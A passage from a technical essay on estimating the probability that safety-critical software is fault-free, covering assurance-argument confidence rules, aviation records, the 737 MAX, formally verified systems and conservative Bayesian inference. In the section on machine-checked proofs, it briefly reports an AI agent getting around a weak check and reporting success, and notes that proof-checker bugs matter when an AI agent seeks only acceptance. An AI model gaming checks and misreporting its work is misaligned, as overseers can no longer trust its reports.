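This last figure is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone, so extra evidence can lower confidence under the new method, as it did under the old one. The multiplication assumes that the whole argument is worthless if the side-claim is false. But if the only problem is that the two methods overlap, the rule for contained subclaims still gives at least 95%. Allowing for the side-claim being either true or false gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%.

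The 99.5% may be too high, because multiplying the doubts counts the assessor's initial optimism twice, once in each figure. Suppose the assessor was 80% sure that there was no unreachable code before seeing any evidence, which is odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone would raise the odds to 19 to 1, and static analysis alone to 9 to 1. If the two results are independent once it is known whether such code exists, Bayes' rule gives combined odds of 4 × (19/4) × (9/4), or about 43 to 1. Confidence is then 97.7%, and the doubt is more than four times what the new rule gives.

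The rule for partitioned subclaims needs even more care. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is right if exactly one of the three cases applies and each confidence is the probability that the parent claim is true in that case. But if each figure is the probability that the developers have eliminated that source of danger, and the top claim is that none remains, the claim's probability cannot exceed the lowest figure, 80%, and could be as low as 65%. Fault-freeness is a claim of this kind, since a single fault makes it false. An assessor who wants a probability of fault-freeness from a list of hazards should therefore still add the doubts.

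When subclaims build on each other, the new rule just multiplies their conditional probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a safety case by Barrett and colleagues for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developers have to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. The confidences in these stages were 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming that the earlier stages had worked, so the overall confidence is about 22%. The old product rule gives the same answer and is exact here.

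### Networks, belief functions and doing without numbers

Some dependencies are too complex for any of these rules. For example, a mistaken specification makes both the program and the test oracle more likely to be wrong. An assessor can model these links with a Bayesian belief network, and software then calculates how any observation changes the other probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby build a small network of this kind for testing. They report a 33% chance that an incorrect program passes its tests, which falls to 13% if assessors first insist on a specification that is easy to test. However, the probabilities they print give 14% and 8%. To get the reported results, an incorrect program with a bad oracle would have to pass about 86% of the time, instead of the printed 30%. The stricter specification lowers the chance in both cases, and they say the inputs were "plucked from the air",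 but the discrepancy illustrates how hard it is to spot a wrong entry in a network from its output.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, they might assign 0.8 to "this evidence is sufficient", 0.1 to "it is insufficient" and 0.1 to neither. The belief that the evidence is sufficient is then 0.8, and the plausibility, which adds the uncommitted 0.1, is 0.9. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining such assignments from different sources. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory suits the interpretation of ambiguous evidence, such as a blurred view of a traffic light, but not the logical steps that follow.

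Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) avoid numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, warning that probabilities can suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They mark a claim as true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise as uncertain. They apply this to software that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim, that the software matches on-site inspection, came out as uncertain because nobody had settled whether human inspectors find more cracks on site than in photographs. This method cannot supply the probability of fault-freeness that the reliability calculations need.

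### Counterexamples from NASA

The best-known criticism of putting numbers on confidence in arguments is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve methods, most of them based on Bayesian networks or on Dempster-Shafer theory and its relatives. They changed a few details in the inventors' own examples to see whether the answers still made sense, and found counterexamples for nine methods. The other three had no published example that they could reproduce and adapt.

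One Dempster-Shafer method rated how well the evidence showed that a system was free of 21 hazards. With good evidence throughout, the top claim scored 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. When they then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

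A method based on Bayesian networks gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety. Another method's score depended on whether different people had written and checked the hazard log, and whether there was information about their competence. Two engineers could earn a very high score even if that information showed they were incompetent.

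Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the methods worked. One team had compared its formulas with the judgments of 31 master's students, but had used the same data to set up the formulas. Another had shown its method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether a critical system goes into service.

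Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the trouble comes from using one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject the case with strongly unfavourable evidence before calculating anything. They would reject the incomplete hazard list at the same point. Even if they didn't, multiplying 90% confidence in the other subclaims by 0.1%, as the new method requires, would give 0.09%, so the reply fully answers the hazard-list example.

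It only partly solves the problem of hidden weak evidence. Nineteen subclaims at 95% and one at 50%, equally weighted, still average about 93%, so people have to notice the weak one without help from the average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the older rules as an extra warning. For the same twenty subclaims, the sum of doubts gives zero confidence.

The relabelling problem also remains if subclaims get equal weights. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because we would naturally have less confidence in smaller parts. That may be true when developers divide a set of tests, but it need not be true of hazards. A better answer is to divide the stronger subclaim's weight among its parts, which keeps the average at 72.5%. Someone still has to justify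 the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found no guidance on choosing them beyond the published examples, which gave every hazard the same weight.

Their demand for evidence remains unmet. The 2025 report has worked examples but no trial showing that different assessors reach similar numbers or that the numbers predict anything. Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2024 that the absolute values from their older rules meant little, and they recommend the new rules mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort is worthwhile. That use is sensible, but a probability of fault-freeness has to be right in absolute terms.

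Rushby offers another way to get a number: treat the judgment that a whole case is sound as grounds for a confidence figure such as 0.9. He interprets this figure as a prediction that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, no more than one would ever have a critical failure. Ten systems would be too few to check this prediction, because even if each had exactly a one in ten chance of a critical failure, there would be about a 26% chance that two or more would fail.

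## Comparing that number with how often assured systems prove faulty

An assessor who is 95% sure that a program is fault-free should expect about one in 20 programs with equally good evidence to contain a dangerous fault. The obvious check is to count how many such programs prove faulty. If 59 comparable systems had gone through the same assurance and none had proved faulty, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that at least 95% of such systems are fault-free. If one had proved faulty, the same claim would need 93 systems. These are small numbers for an industry that has used DO-178B and its successor for over 30 years, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

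### The experiment proposed in 2014

Rushby and colleagues proposed a test of their theory at a workshop in Newcastle in 2014. They thought it was no use judging a standard by how far it reduces faults or failures. Critical software should reach its final checks with no faults left to find, and should then run without failing, so there would be little to measure. They wanted to test two hypotheses about the theory instead:

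- The numbers work. Plausible probabilities of fault-freeness, together with flight tests and early service, give enough confidence to justify certifying an aircraft.
- Certifiers find this account of their work plausible enough to build on.

To get the probabilities, the researchers would ask certifiers about one group of DO-178C objectives at a time. In their sample question, certifiers consider 100 systems that have met all seven objectives in one section of the standard and estimate how many might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The researchers would also look at how many such systems had been in use without ever failing in that way. A Bayesian belief network would combine the answers into a figure for the whole standard, and a separate model would track how confidence changes as a fleet grows. The researchers would then show the populated model to certifiers. If the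 certifiers accepted its structure, the next step would be to base the probabilities on firmer evidence.

The question to certifiers may be too coarse. Suppose there are ten groups of objectives, each dealing with a different source of faults, and a certifier answers "one in 100" for every group. The doubts add up to 10%, which guarantees only a 90% probability that the system is free of faults. To reach 95%, the answers would have to average one in 200, and probably nobody can tell from memory whether a rate is one in 100 or one in 200. A larger problem is that both hypotheses could be confirmed even if the probabilities were wrong, because certifiers can find a mistaken figure plausible.

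No results from the experiment appear to have been published. A decade later, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) were still asking companies and regulators to study how often and how badly safety claims had been wrong.

In the same year, *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) made a rival proposal, which was to verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to the standard. One team would work to Level D, and another would work to Level C and then add the activities for Levels B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. This would measure how well verification catches faults, whereas certifiers need to know how many faults remain. OpenSSL might now allow a partial answer, because an AI system found 12 previously unknown security flaws in it, according to *AI found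 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. Someone who didn't know about those flaws could verify the old version to Level A and see how many the process catches. Catching all 12 would support a catch rate of at least 78% for flaws of that kind, at 95% confidence.

### What the airline record counts

The usual evidence for DO-178B is that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because its software failed to implement its requirements. Daniels cited a population of over 22,000 certified jets, which Daniels and Tudor updated to 27,012 in 2022. The record is impressive, but thousands of those jets run copies of the same programs, and some are of designs that predate the standard. Estimating the probability that a program is fault-free requires the number of different programs, which neither paper gives.

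The zero also depends on leaving out mistakes in requirements. Daniels and Tudor describe two Airbus A320 accidents in which the software met its requirements. At Warsaw in 1993, the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the software waited for weight on both main landing gear struts, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. At São Paulo in 2007, a rule that neither reverser could deploy unless both thrust levers were at idle or in reverse contributed to the accident, because the pilot had moved only one lever. Both rules are faults under the definition used for fault-freeness, as are the fuel-system requirements on the Airbus A340.

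In a more recent A320 case, described in Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), a JetBlue aircraft pitched down without any command in October 2025, with 15 reported injuries. Airbus then ordered urgent fixes to about 6,000 aircraft, over half the global fleet, because of a software problem in a flight-control computer. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. In a mailing-list thread, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), one safety engineer was astonished that the designers had apparently "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The recall counts as one faulty program in an estimate of fault-freeness, however many aircraft were running it.

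With the Boeing 737 MAX, that makes five known problems in three airliner families. If there were 50 comparable families, 6% of them would have had a dangerous fault. If each family had ten critical programs and the five problems were in different programs, five of the 500 programs, or 1%, would have had one. Neither percentage is an estimate, because both population sizes are invented and these faults are only the well-known ones. But they show that "95% likely to be fault-free" can look reckless if we count airliner families and cautious if we count programs.

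Accidents are also a poor measure of failures, since crews often recover. Daniels gives the example of a Boeing 777 in which a unit supplying air and motion data failed, and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. He worries that airlines have relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are losing the ability to cope without it.

A calculation in Bishop (2013), *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, helps to separate safety from freedom from faults. Testing can support a claimed dangerous failure rate of perhaps 10^-4 per hour for one system. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 5 × 10^7 flight hours a year worldwide, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners had about 40 accidents a year from all causes. Even if software had caused every one, the average would be 8 × 10^-9 accidents per system-hour.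 This record is good evidence that avionics software rarely causes accidents, but a system can have faults and still be that safe if those faults are rare or if pilots and backups can handle them. Bishop found "very little empirical evidence" that meeting a standard such as IEC 61508 produces the failure rates linked to it.

### Airworthiness directives

Airworthiness directives may be a better source than accidents. *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, by the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, explains that a directive is an order to correct a type of aircraft when evidence shows that its safety may be compromised. Each such directive records a problem that certification missed, whether or not anyone was hurt.

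*Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (Shooman, 1996) addressed this question, and Bishop and colleagues still cite it alongside the FAA's directives. Strigini's June 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, lists an analysis of the directives as a "future report". The talk also gives an example in which 10% of newly certified airliner models prove much worse than claimed. Strigini made up this figure to illustrate the arithmetic.

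The directives are hard to count because they often don't mention software, as Bishop warns in *Looking for information about safety-critical software faults in road vehicles*. He thinks, though, that an order to update a flight control system is almost certainly about software. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an industry source who says that mandatory software updates can also reach airlines by other routes, so a count of directives would miss some. An analyst would also need to divide the count by the number of certified programs. Lists of incidents don't include that number either. Prokop's NASA study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. It is useful for deciding which kinds of error to guard against, but it cannot give the share of programs that have errors because it lists only errors.

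Evidence about the software levels themselves is also limited. Daniels cites Andy German, who ran static analysis on avionics software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. Code in even the best programming language had one anomaly per 250 lines. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 400. If nobody removed them, each would need less than about a one in 8,000 chance of being dangerous for the program to be 95% likely to be fault-free, assuming those chances are independent. Many anomalies are harmless, and developers can fix the ones they find, so German's result doesn't refute such a claim. But it doesn't support the idea that the extra objectives at Level A add a lot more confidence.

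### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a clear recent example of an approved safety claim that was wrong. Its engines sat in a different position from those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Two aircraft crashed as a result, in October 2018 and March 2019. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the death toll as 346 and attributes the crashes partly to excessive reliance on the manufacturer to certify its own work.

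Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classified this as "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic. The classification assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the nose-down movement and counter it with the normal controls. Boeing checked this in a simulator by reproducing the movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The pilots in those tests therefore didn't face the stall warning and the alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings that the same failure set off in the accidents.

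Daniels and Tudor note that the software met its requirements, so a proof of the code would have succeeded. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) argues that formal methods could still have helped if engineers had used them to specify how the system should behave when a component failed.

Five weeks after the first crash, the FAA estimated that if nobody changed MCAS, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the analysis public a year later. At 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, that fleet would fly about 4.8 × 10^8 hours, so 15 accidents is a rate of roughly 3 × 10^-8 per hour. This is about 30 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition but well within the limit of 10^-5 for a major one, which would allow about 4,800 occurrences in the same fleet. The classification had made the numerical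 target almost irrelevant, because calculating failure rates could not correct a mistaken belief about what pilots would do.

Even the FAA's estimate looks optimistic. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them in March 2019, less than two years after the first delivery. Even if 400 aircraft had each flown 3,000 hours a year for two full years, two crashes would give a rate of about 8 × 10^-7 per hour, or 800 times the limit. Two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are enough to rule out a rate near 10^-9.

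### Faults in software with machine-checked proofs

The probability of fault-freeness should be highest for software whose developers have proved it correct and had a computer check the proof. The best study of such systems is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017). They spent more than eight months examining three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, compared the systems with each other, and tested them with faulty networks and file systems.

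They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols the developers had proved correct. The table groups these bugs by location. It also includes a system from 2026, a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs.

| System | Proved code | Specification | Verification tools | Unproved code around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
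| Chapar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| zlib in Lean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the bugs in the 2017 study were in the thin layer that connects proved code to the operating system and network. Verdi's servers, for example, assumed that a single read from a network connection would return a client's whole request and crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Two of the IronFleet bugs were more worrying for an assessor because they could make the checking tools accept incorrect programs.

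An assessor could count this as three successes out of three, because no proved protocol had a known bug, or as none out of three, because every complete system had one. Even the favourable count is weak evidence about other projects, because three protocols without known bugs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 63% of proved protocols being faulty. Fonseca and colleagues also found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs, which is a better reason to think that the proofs helped.

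Compilers show the same pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs and compared what different compilers did with them. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point, including CompCert, most of which had a machine-checked proof. CompCert's errors were in its unproved parts. After its developers dealt with these, the researchers found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

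AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to prove programs correct and to search them for faults. An AI system converted zlib to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem, given in a presentation (Lean, 2026), is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, which doesn't cover compressed files from other sources. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of altered or random inputs. The article, as excerpted on jmason.ie, reports 105 million runs with no memory errors in the application's own code. Both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was a buffer overflow in the software that runs every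 Lean program.

Mistakes in specifications can survive any amount of proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved it, discharging 49,280 proof obligations. The defects that remained included an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a function that derived encryption keys with parts in the wrong order but still passed every obligation. In one case an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar effort in which reviewers found real defects in the specifications, including some that came from published standards.

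The proof checkers have had faults as well. In July 2026, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepted it, and so did an independently written checker. Six weeks later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof that exploited a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. These bugs are unlikely to affect a proof by someone who isn't trying to exploit them, but they matter more if the author is an AI agent whose only goal is to get the proof accepted.

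With a machine-checked proof, an assessor can justifiably have very little doubt about the code it covers. The assessor needs separate probabilities of error for the specification, the surrounding code and the assumptions about users, and the record suggests that most of the remaining doubt should be about these.

### Missing faults and selective records

These counts include only the faults that people have found. Three of the OpenSSL flaws had been in the code for 25 to 27 years, despite continual scrutiny by people and tools, and one was older than OpenSSL. A count made in 2020 would have included none of them. The proved code above, which has no known faults, may also have undiscovered ones, but this is less likely because a proof excludes whole classes of error.

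Published cases make faults look more common than they are, because people write up accidents and embarrassing bugs in famous software but not a control program that works for 40 years. But manufacturers can keep quiet about faults they fix before anything goes wrong, which makes faults look rarer. Daniels doubted that industry would release the service histories needed to evaluate DO-178B, or even that those histories existed.

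Better search methods also make comparisons over time unreliable. If AI tools find three times as many faults in this decade's software as people found in the last decade's, the newer software may still contain fewer faults. A fair comparison would apply the same tools to both, with the same effort. Each improvement in searching brings the share of programs found faulty closer to the true share, but by an unknown amount.

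### How well calibrated the experts are

Without a usable record, the 95% has to come largely from judgment. An assessor is well calibrated if the claims they call 95% likely are true about 95% of the time. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested people's calibration with general-knowledge questions in the 1970s. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right, they were wrong more than one time in ten.

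Experts can do badly on their own subject too. In another study from the 1970s, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

The Space Shuttle's record provides a rare chance to check estimates of a small probability against outcomes. Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about one in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The engineers were close, so experts can sometimes estimate such probabilities well, but managers and engineers on the same programme disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

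There seems to be no comparable study of people who certify software. One would be difficult because a fault may take 30 years to appear, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Even if every fault were known, the study would need many systems. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that each of 100 independent programs is free of faults, but 10% of such programs are faulty. Investigators who treated ten or more faulty programs as proof of overconfidence would miss it about 45% of the time.

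One obstacle, according to Bishop and colleagues, is that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. They therefore treat approved claims as true, and nobody records how much the assessors doubted them. Recording those doubts would at least let later researchers score them. Assessors could get quicker feedback by predicting smaller things, such as how many faults the next review will find. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, but they wouldn't test the assessors' judgment about the faults that every review misses.

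## Updating the belief with failure-free operation

Suppose an assessor settles on a 90% probability that a program is fault-free, and the program then handles 1,000 realistic demands without failing. This should make the assessor more optimistic, by an amount that depends on how often the program would fail if it did have a fault. That frequency is hard to estimate. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that an expert in critical software has usually worked on only a few products and never learned the true probability of failure on demand of the reliable ones.

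Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and CBI calculates the worst prediction that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Bishop, Bloomfield and others introduced the approach in 2011. Strigini and Povyakalo applied it to fault-freeness in 2013, in a version where the assessor needs to state only one number, Pp.

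### From a prior to a prediction

Suppose the program has handled n demands without failing, and its owners want it to handle the next m without failing too. Assume for now that demands are independent and that, if the program is faulty, its pfd is a known value q.

1. Before the run, the chance of a clean record over the n past demands was Pp + (1 − Pp)(1 − q)^n.
2. By the same reasoning, the chance of surviving the past and future demands together was Pp + (1 − Pp)(1 − q)^(n+m).
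3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the future demands, given the clean record:

P(no failure in the next m) = [Pp + (1 − Pp)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [Pp + (1 − Pp)(1 − q)^n].

We still need to find the q that makes this prediction as low as possible. The table shows the results for a Pp of 0.9, 1,000 past demands and 1,000 future ones.

| Pfd if the program is faulty | Chance that a faulty program passes the first 1,000 | Probability of a fault after the clean run | Chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
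|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 99% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| 10^-4 | 90% | 9.1% | 99.1% |
| 7.2 × 10^-4 | 49% | 5.1% | 97.4% |
| 10^-3 | 37% | 3.9% | 97.5% |
| 10^-2 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 99.9995% |

A program with a pfd of 10^-2 would almost certainly have failed during the first 1,000 demands, so the failure-free run practically rules out that value. A fault with a pfd of 10^-5 could easily have gone unnoticed, but it is also unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000 demands. The worst value lies between them, where a fault has a fair chance of causing no failure in the first 1,000 demands and a fair chance of causing one in the next 1,000.

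### Why a single value is the worst

A real assessor would spread their belief over many possible pfds, and it might seem that some spread could be worse than any single value. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that none is. Suppose half of the faulty programs would pass the first 1,000 demands 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. On average, a faulty program passes 50% of the time. With a Pp of 0.9, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 is then

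(0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.1²)/2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 99.1%.

If every faulty program instead had the same 50% chance of passing, the answer would be

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 97.4%.

The spread gives a more favourable prediction because the failure-free run is evidence that the program, if faulty, has one of the lower pfds in the spread. With a single value, the run can't shift belief towards a lower pfd. The general proof replaces any spread with the single pfd that has the same average chance of passing the past demands. This leaves the denominator of the fraction unchanged and, by Hölder's inequality (a standard result about averages of powers), can only lower the numerator.

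### How much a clean run is worth

The minimum is easier to find after a change of variables. Write x for (1 − q)^n, a faulty program's chance of passing the past demands, and r for m/n, the ratio of future to past demands. The prediction becomes

[Pp + (1 − Pp)x^(1+r)] / [Pp + (1 − Pp)x].

Setting its derivative to zero shows that, at the lowest point, the prediction equals (1 + r)x^r. When r = 1, the solution is x = √Pp / (1 + √Pp), and the guaranteed minimum is

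2√Pp / (1 + √Pp).

This is 82.8% for a Pp of 0.5 and 97.4% for a Pp of 0.9. Other ratios need a numerical solution.

| Future demands ÷ past demands | Pp = 0.5 | Pp = 0.9 | Pp = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The results depend almost entirely on the ratio of future to past demands, so they apply equally to 100 demands and to a million. In one of Strigini and Povyakalo's examples, a safety system in a car model has a Pp of 0.5, and the whole fleet runs for a year without that system failing. If the fleet stays the same size, the chance of another year without failure is at least 82.8%. Without any belief in fault-freeness, the rule of thumb gave only an even chance of completing as many demands again without failure.

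Testing helps most when it covers more demands than the system will meet in service. A reactor protection system that will face 100 demands in its life can be tested on 1,000. If it passes them all, a Pp of 0.9 guarantees at least a 99.6% chance of a lifetime without failure. For the flight-critical system with 3.6 million flights ahead of it, 10,000 clean flights would raise the guarantee only from 90% to 90.2%. When a system's life is much longer than its testing, the prediction is therefore only about as good as the original judgment of Pp.

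### A pessimistic prior with an optimistic result

An assessor who has no idea how bad a faulty program would be might prefer a uniform prior, which makes every pfd equally likely if the program has a fault. This prior looks cautious because it implies that a faulty program fails on half of all demands on average. With a Pp of 0.9, the uniform prior gives a 90.0% chance of completing the first 1,000 demands without failure, while the worst-case prior from the table gives 94.9%.

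After 1,000 clean demands, the order reverses. The average of (1 − q)^n over a uniform prior is 1/(n + 1), so the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 is

(0.9 + 0.1/2,001) / (0.9 + 0.1/1,001) = 99.994%.

The worst case is 97.4%, so the uniform prior makes the risk of failure about 475 times smaller. (With a Pp of 0.5, it gives 99.95%, against a worst case of 82.8%.)

Under a uniform prior, only one faulty program in 1,000 has a pfd below 10^-3, and nearly all the others would fail early in the test. A failure-free test therefore cuts the probability of a fault from 10% to about 0.01%. But the uniform prior builds in, without evidence, the assumption that nearly all faulty programs fail often. That assumption is probably false for safety software that has already been reviewed and debugged, since faults that cause frequent failures tend to be the first ones developers find.

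The error can be very large over a long life. After 10,000 flights without failure, the uniform prior gives the flight-critical system a 99.999% chance of completing all 3.6 million flights, but the worst-case guarantee is 90.2%. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that an assessor with strong reasons for a particular prior should use it. The worst case is still worth calculating, because the difference between the two results shows how much the prediction depends on that prior.

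### Each question has its own worst case

The worst pfd for a faulty program depends on what the assessor wants to know. The next table again uses a Pp of 0.9 and 1,000 failure-free demands.

| Question | Worst pfd for a faulty program | Guaranteed answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of failure on the next demand? | 1.0 × 10^-3 | At most 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| Will it survive the next 1,000 demands? | 7.2 × 10^-4 | At least 97.4% |
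| Will it survive the next 10,000 demands? | 2.5 × 10^-4 | At least 92.7% |
| Is its pfd at most 10^-4? | Just above 10^-4 | At least 90.9% |
| Is it fault-free? | Just above zero | At least 90% |

An assessor therefore has to find the worst prior separately for each probability they want to bound. The prior that is worst for the next 1,000 demands gives a 94.9% probability that the program is fault-free, but other priors with the same Pp give a lower probability, so 94.9% isn't conservative.

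In the last row, the clean run has not raised the probability at all. Someone who sees a program survive any number of demands cannot tell whether it has no faults or has one that almost never causes a failure. If all the doubt is about such faults, a clean run is equally likely either way and provides no evidence. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem, and Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), gives the details.

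Zhao lets the assessor state one more belief, a probability w that the pfd is worse than some value y. The worst prior then has three points. It puts Pp at zero, w at y, and everything else just above zero. After n clean demands, the probability of fault-freeness is at least

Pp / [1 − w + w(1 − y)^n].

As n grows, this rises towards a limit of Pp/(1 − w). Suppose the assessor assigns 90% probability to fault-freeness, 5% to a pfd worse than 10^-3, and the remaining 5% to values in between. Even an infinite number of failure-free demands would guarantee only 94.7%, because they would rule out the bad programs but not the nearly perfect ones.

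Zhao calls this result disappointing and suggests "pruning", or discarding priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. For example, few people would put 5% probability on one exact pfd, or think that a faulty program is likely to be either almost perfect or almost useless. To illustrate the effect of pruning, Zhao keeps only smooth priors with a single peak, drawn from the beta family of distributions.

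| Clean demands | Any prior that fits the stated beliefs | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 99.9% |

The pruning has to come before the assessor sees the test results, or it would just be a way of changing inconvenient beliefs. Zhao also concedes that a regulator might reject the beta family as too restrictive, which would be reasonable. Under the worst prior that survives the pruning, only about one faulty program in 1,400 has a pfd below one in a million. Yet in data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in thousands of years. Small safety programs may be different, but an assessor would need evidence of that before ruling out nearly perfect programs.

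The development process could provide more evidence. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) adds the failure-free records of earlier, similar systems from the same process.

### Stating more of the prior

An assessor who can state more than Pp can get a less pessimistic prediction. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the worst prior for an assessor who divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. This prior still puts all of each interval's probability at one point. If there have been no failures, that point is a critical pfd for one interval, and for each of the others it is the end nearer to the critical pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case in which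 the assessor gives one probability to a pfd of zero and treats all other pfds as one interval.

As the assessor adds narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the answer from an ordinary, fully stated prior. Salako and Muhammad use this to show how much the result depends on a prior's details. With a uniform prior and no belief in fault-freeness, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the system will survive the next 46. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, or above 10^-4, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands. Assuming the uniform prior's exact shape therefore lowers the requirement by about 42,000 demands.

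They describe the conservatism of CBI as "relative, not absolute". CBI gives the worst answer for a particular question, record, statistical model and set of stated beliefs, and changing any of these can produce a lower answer.

### What one failure does

A fault-free program never fails, so a single failure reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. The program must then be faulty, and if its pfd is q, its chance of surviving the next m demands is (1 − q)^m, however many successes came before. An assessor who stated only Pp has not ruled out a q close to 1, so the guaranteed probability of surviving them also drops to zero.

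Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches how people treat critical products, even though it seems absurd for a program that has failed once in a million demands. If a system reputed to have no design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service. They then have to fix the fault, show that the failure had another cause, or show that the fault is rare enough to tolerate. Fixing the fault creates a new program, which needs a new prior.

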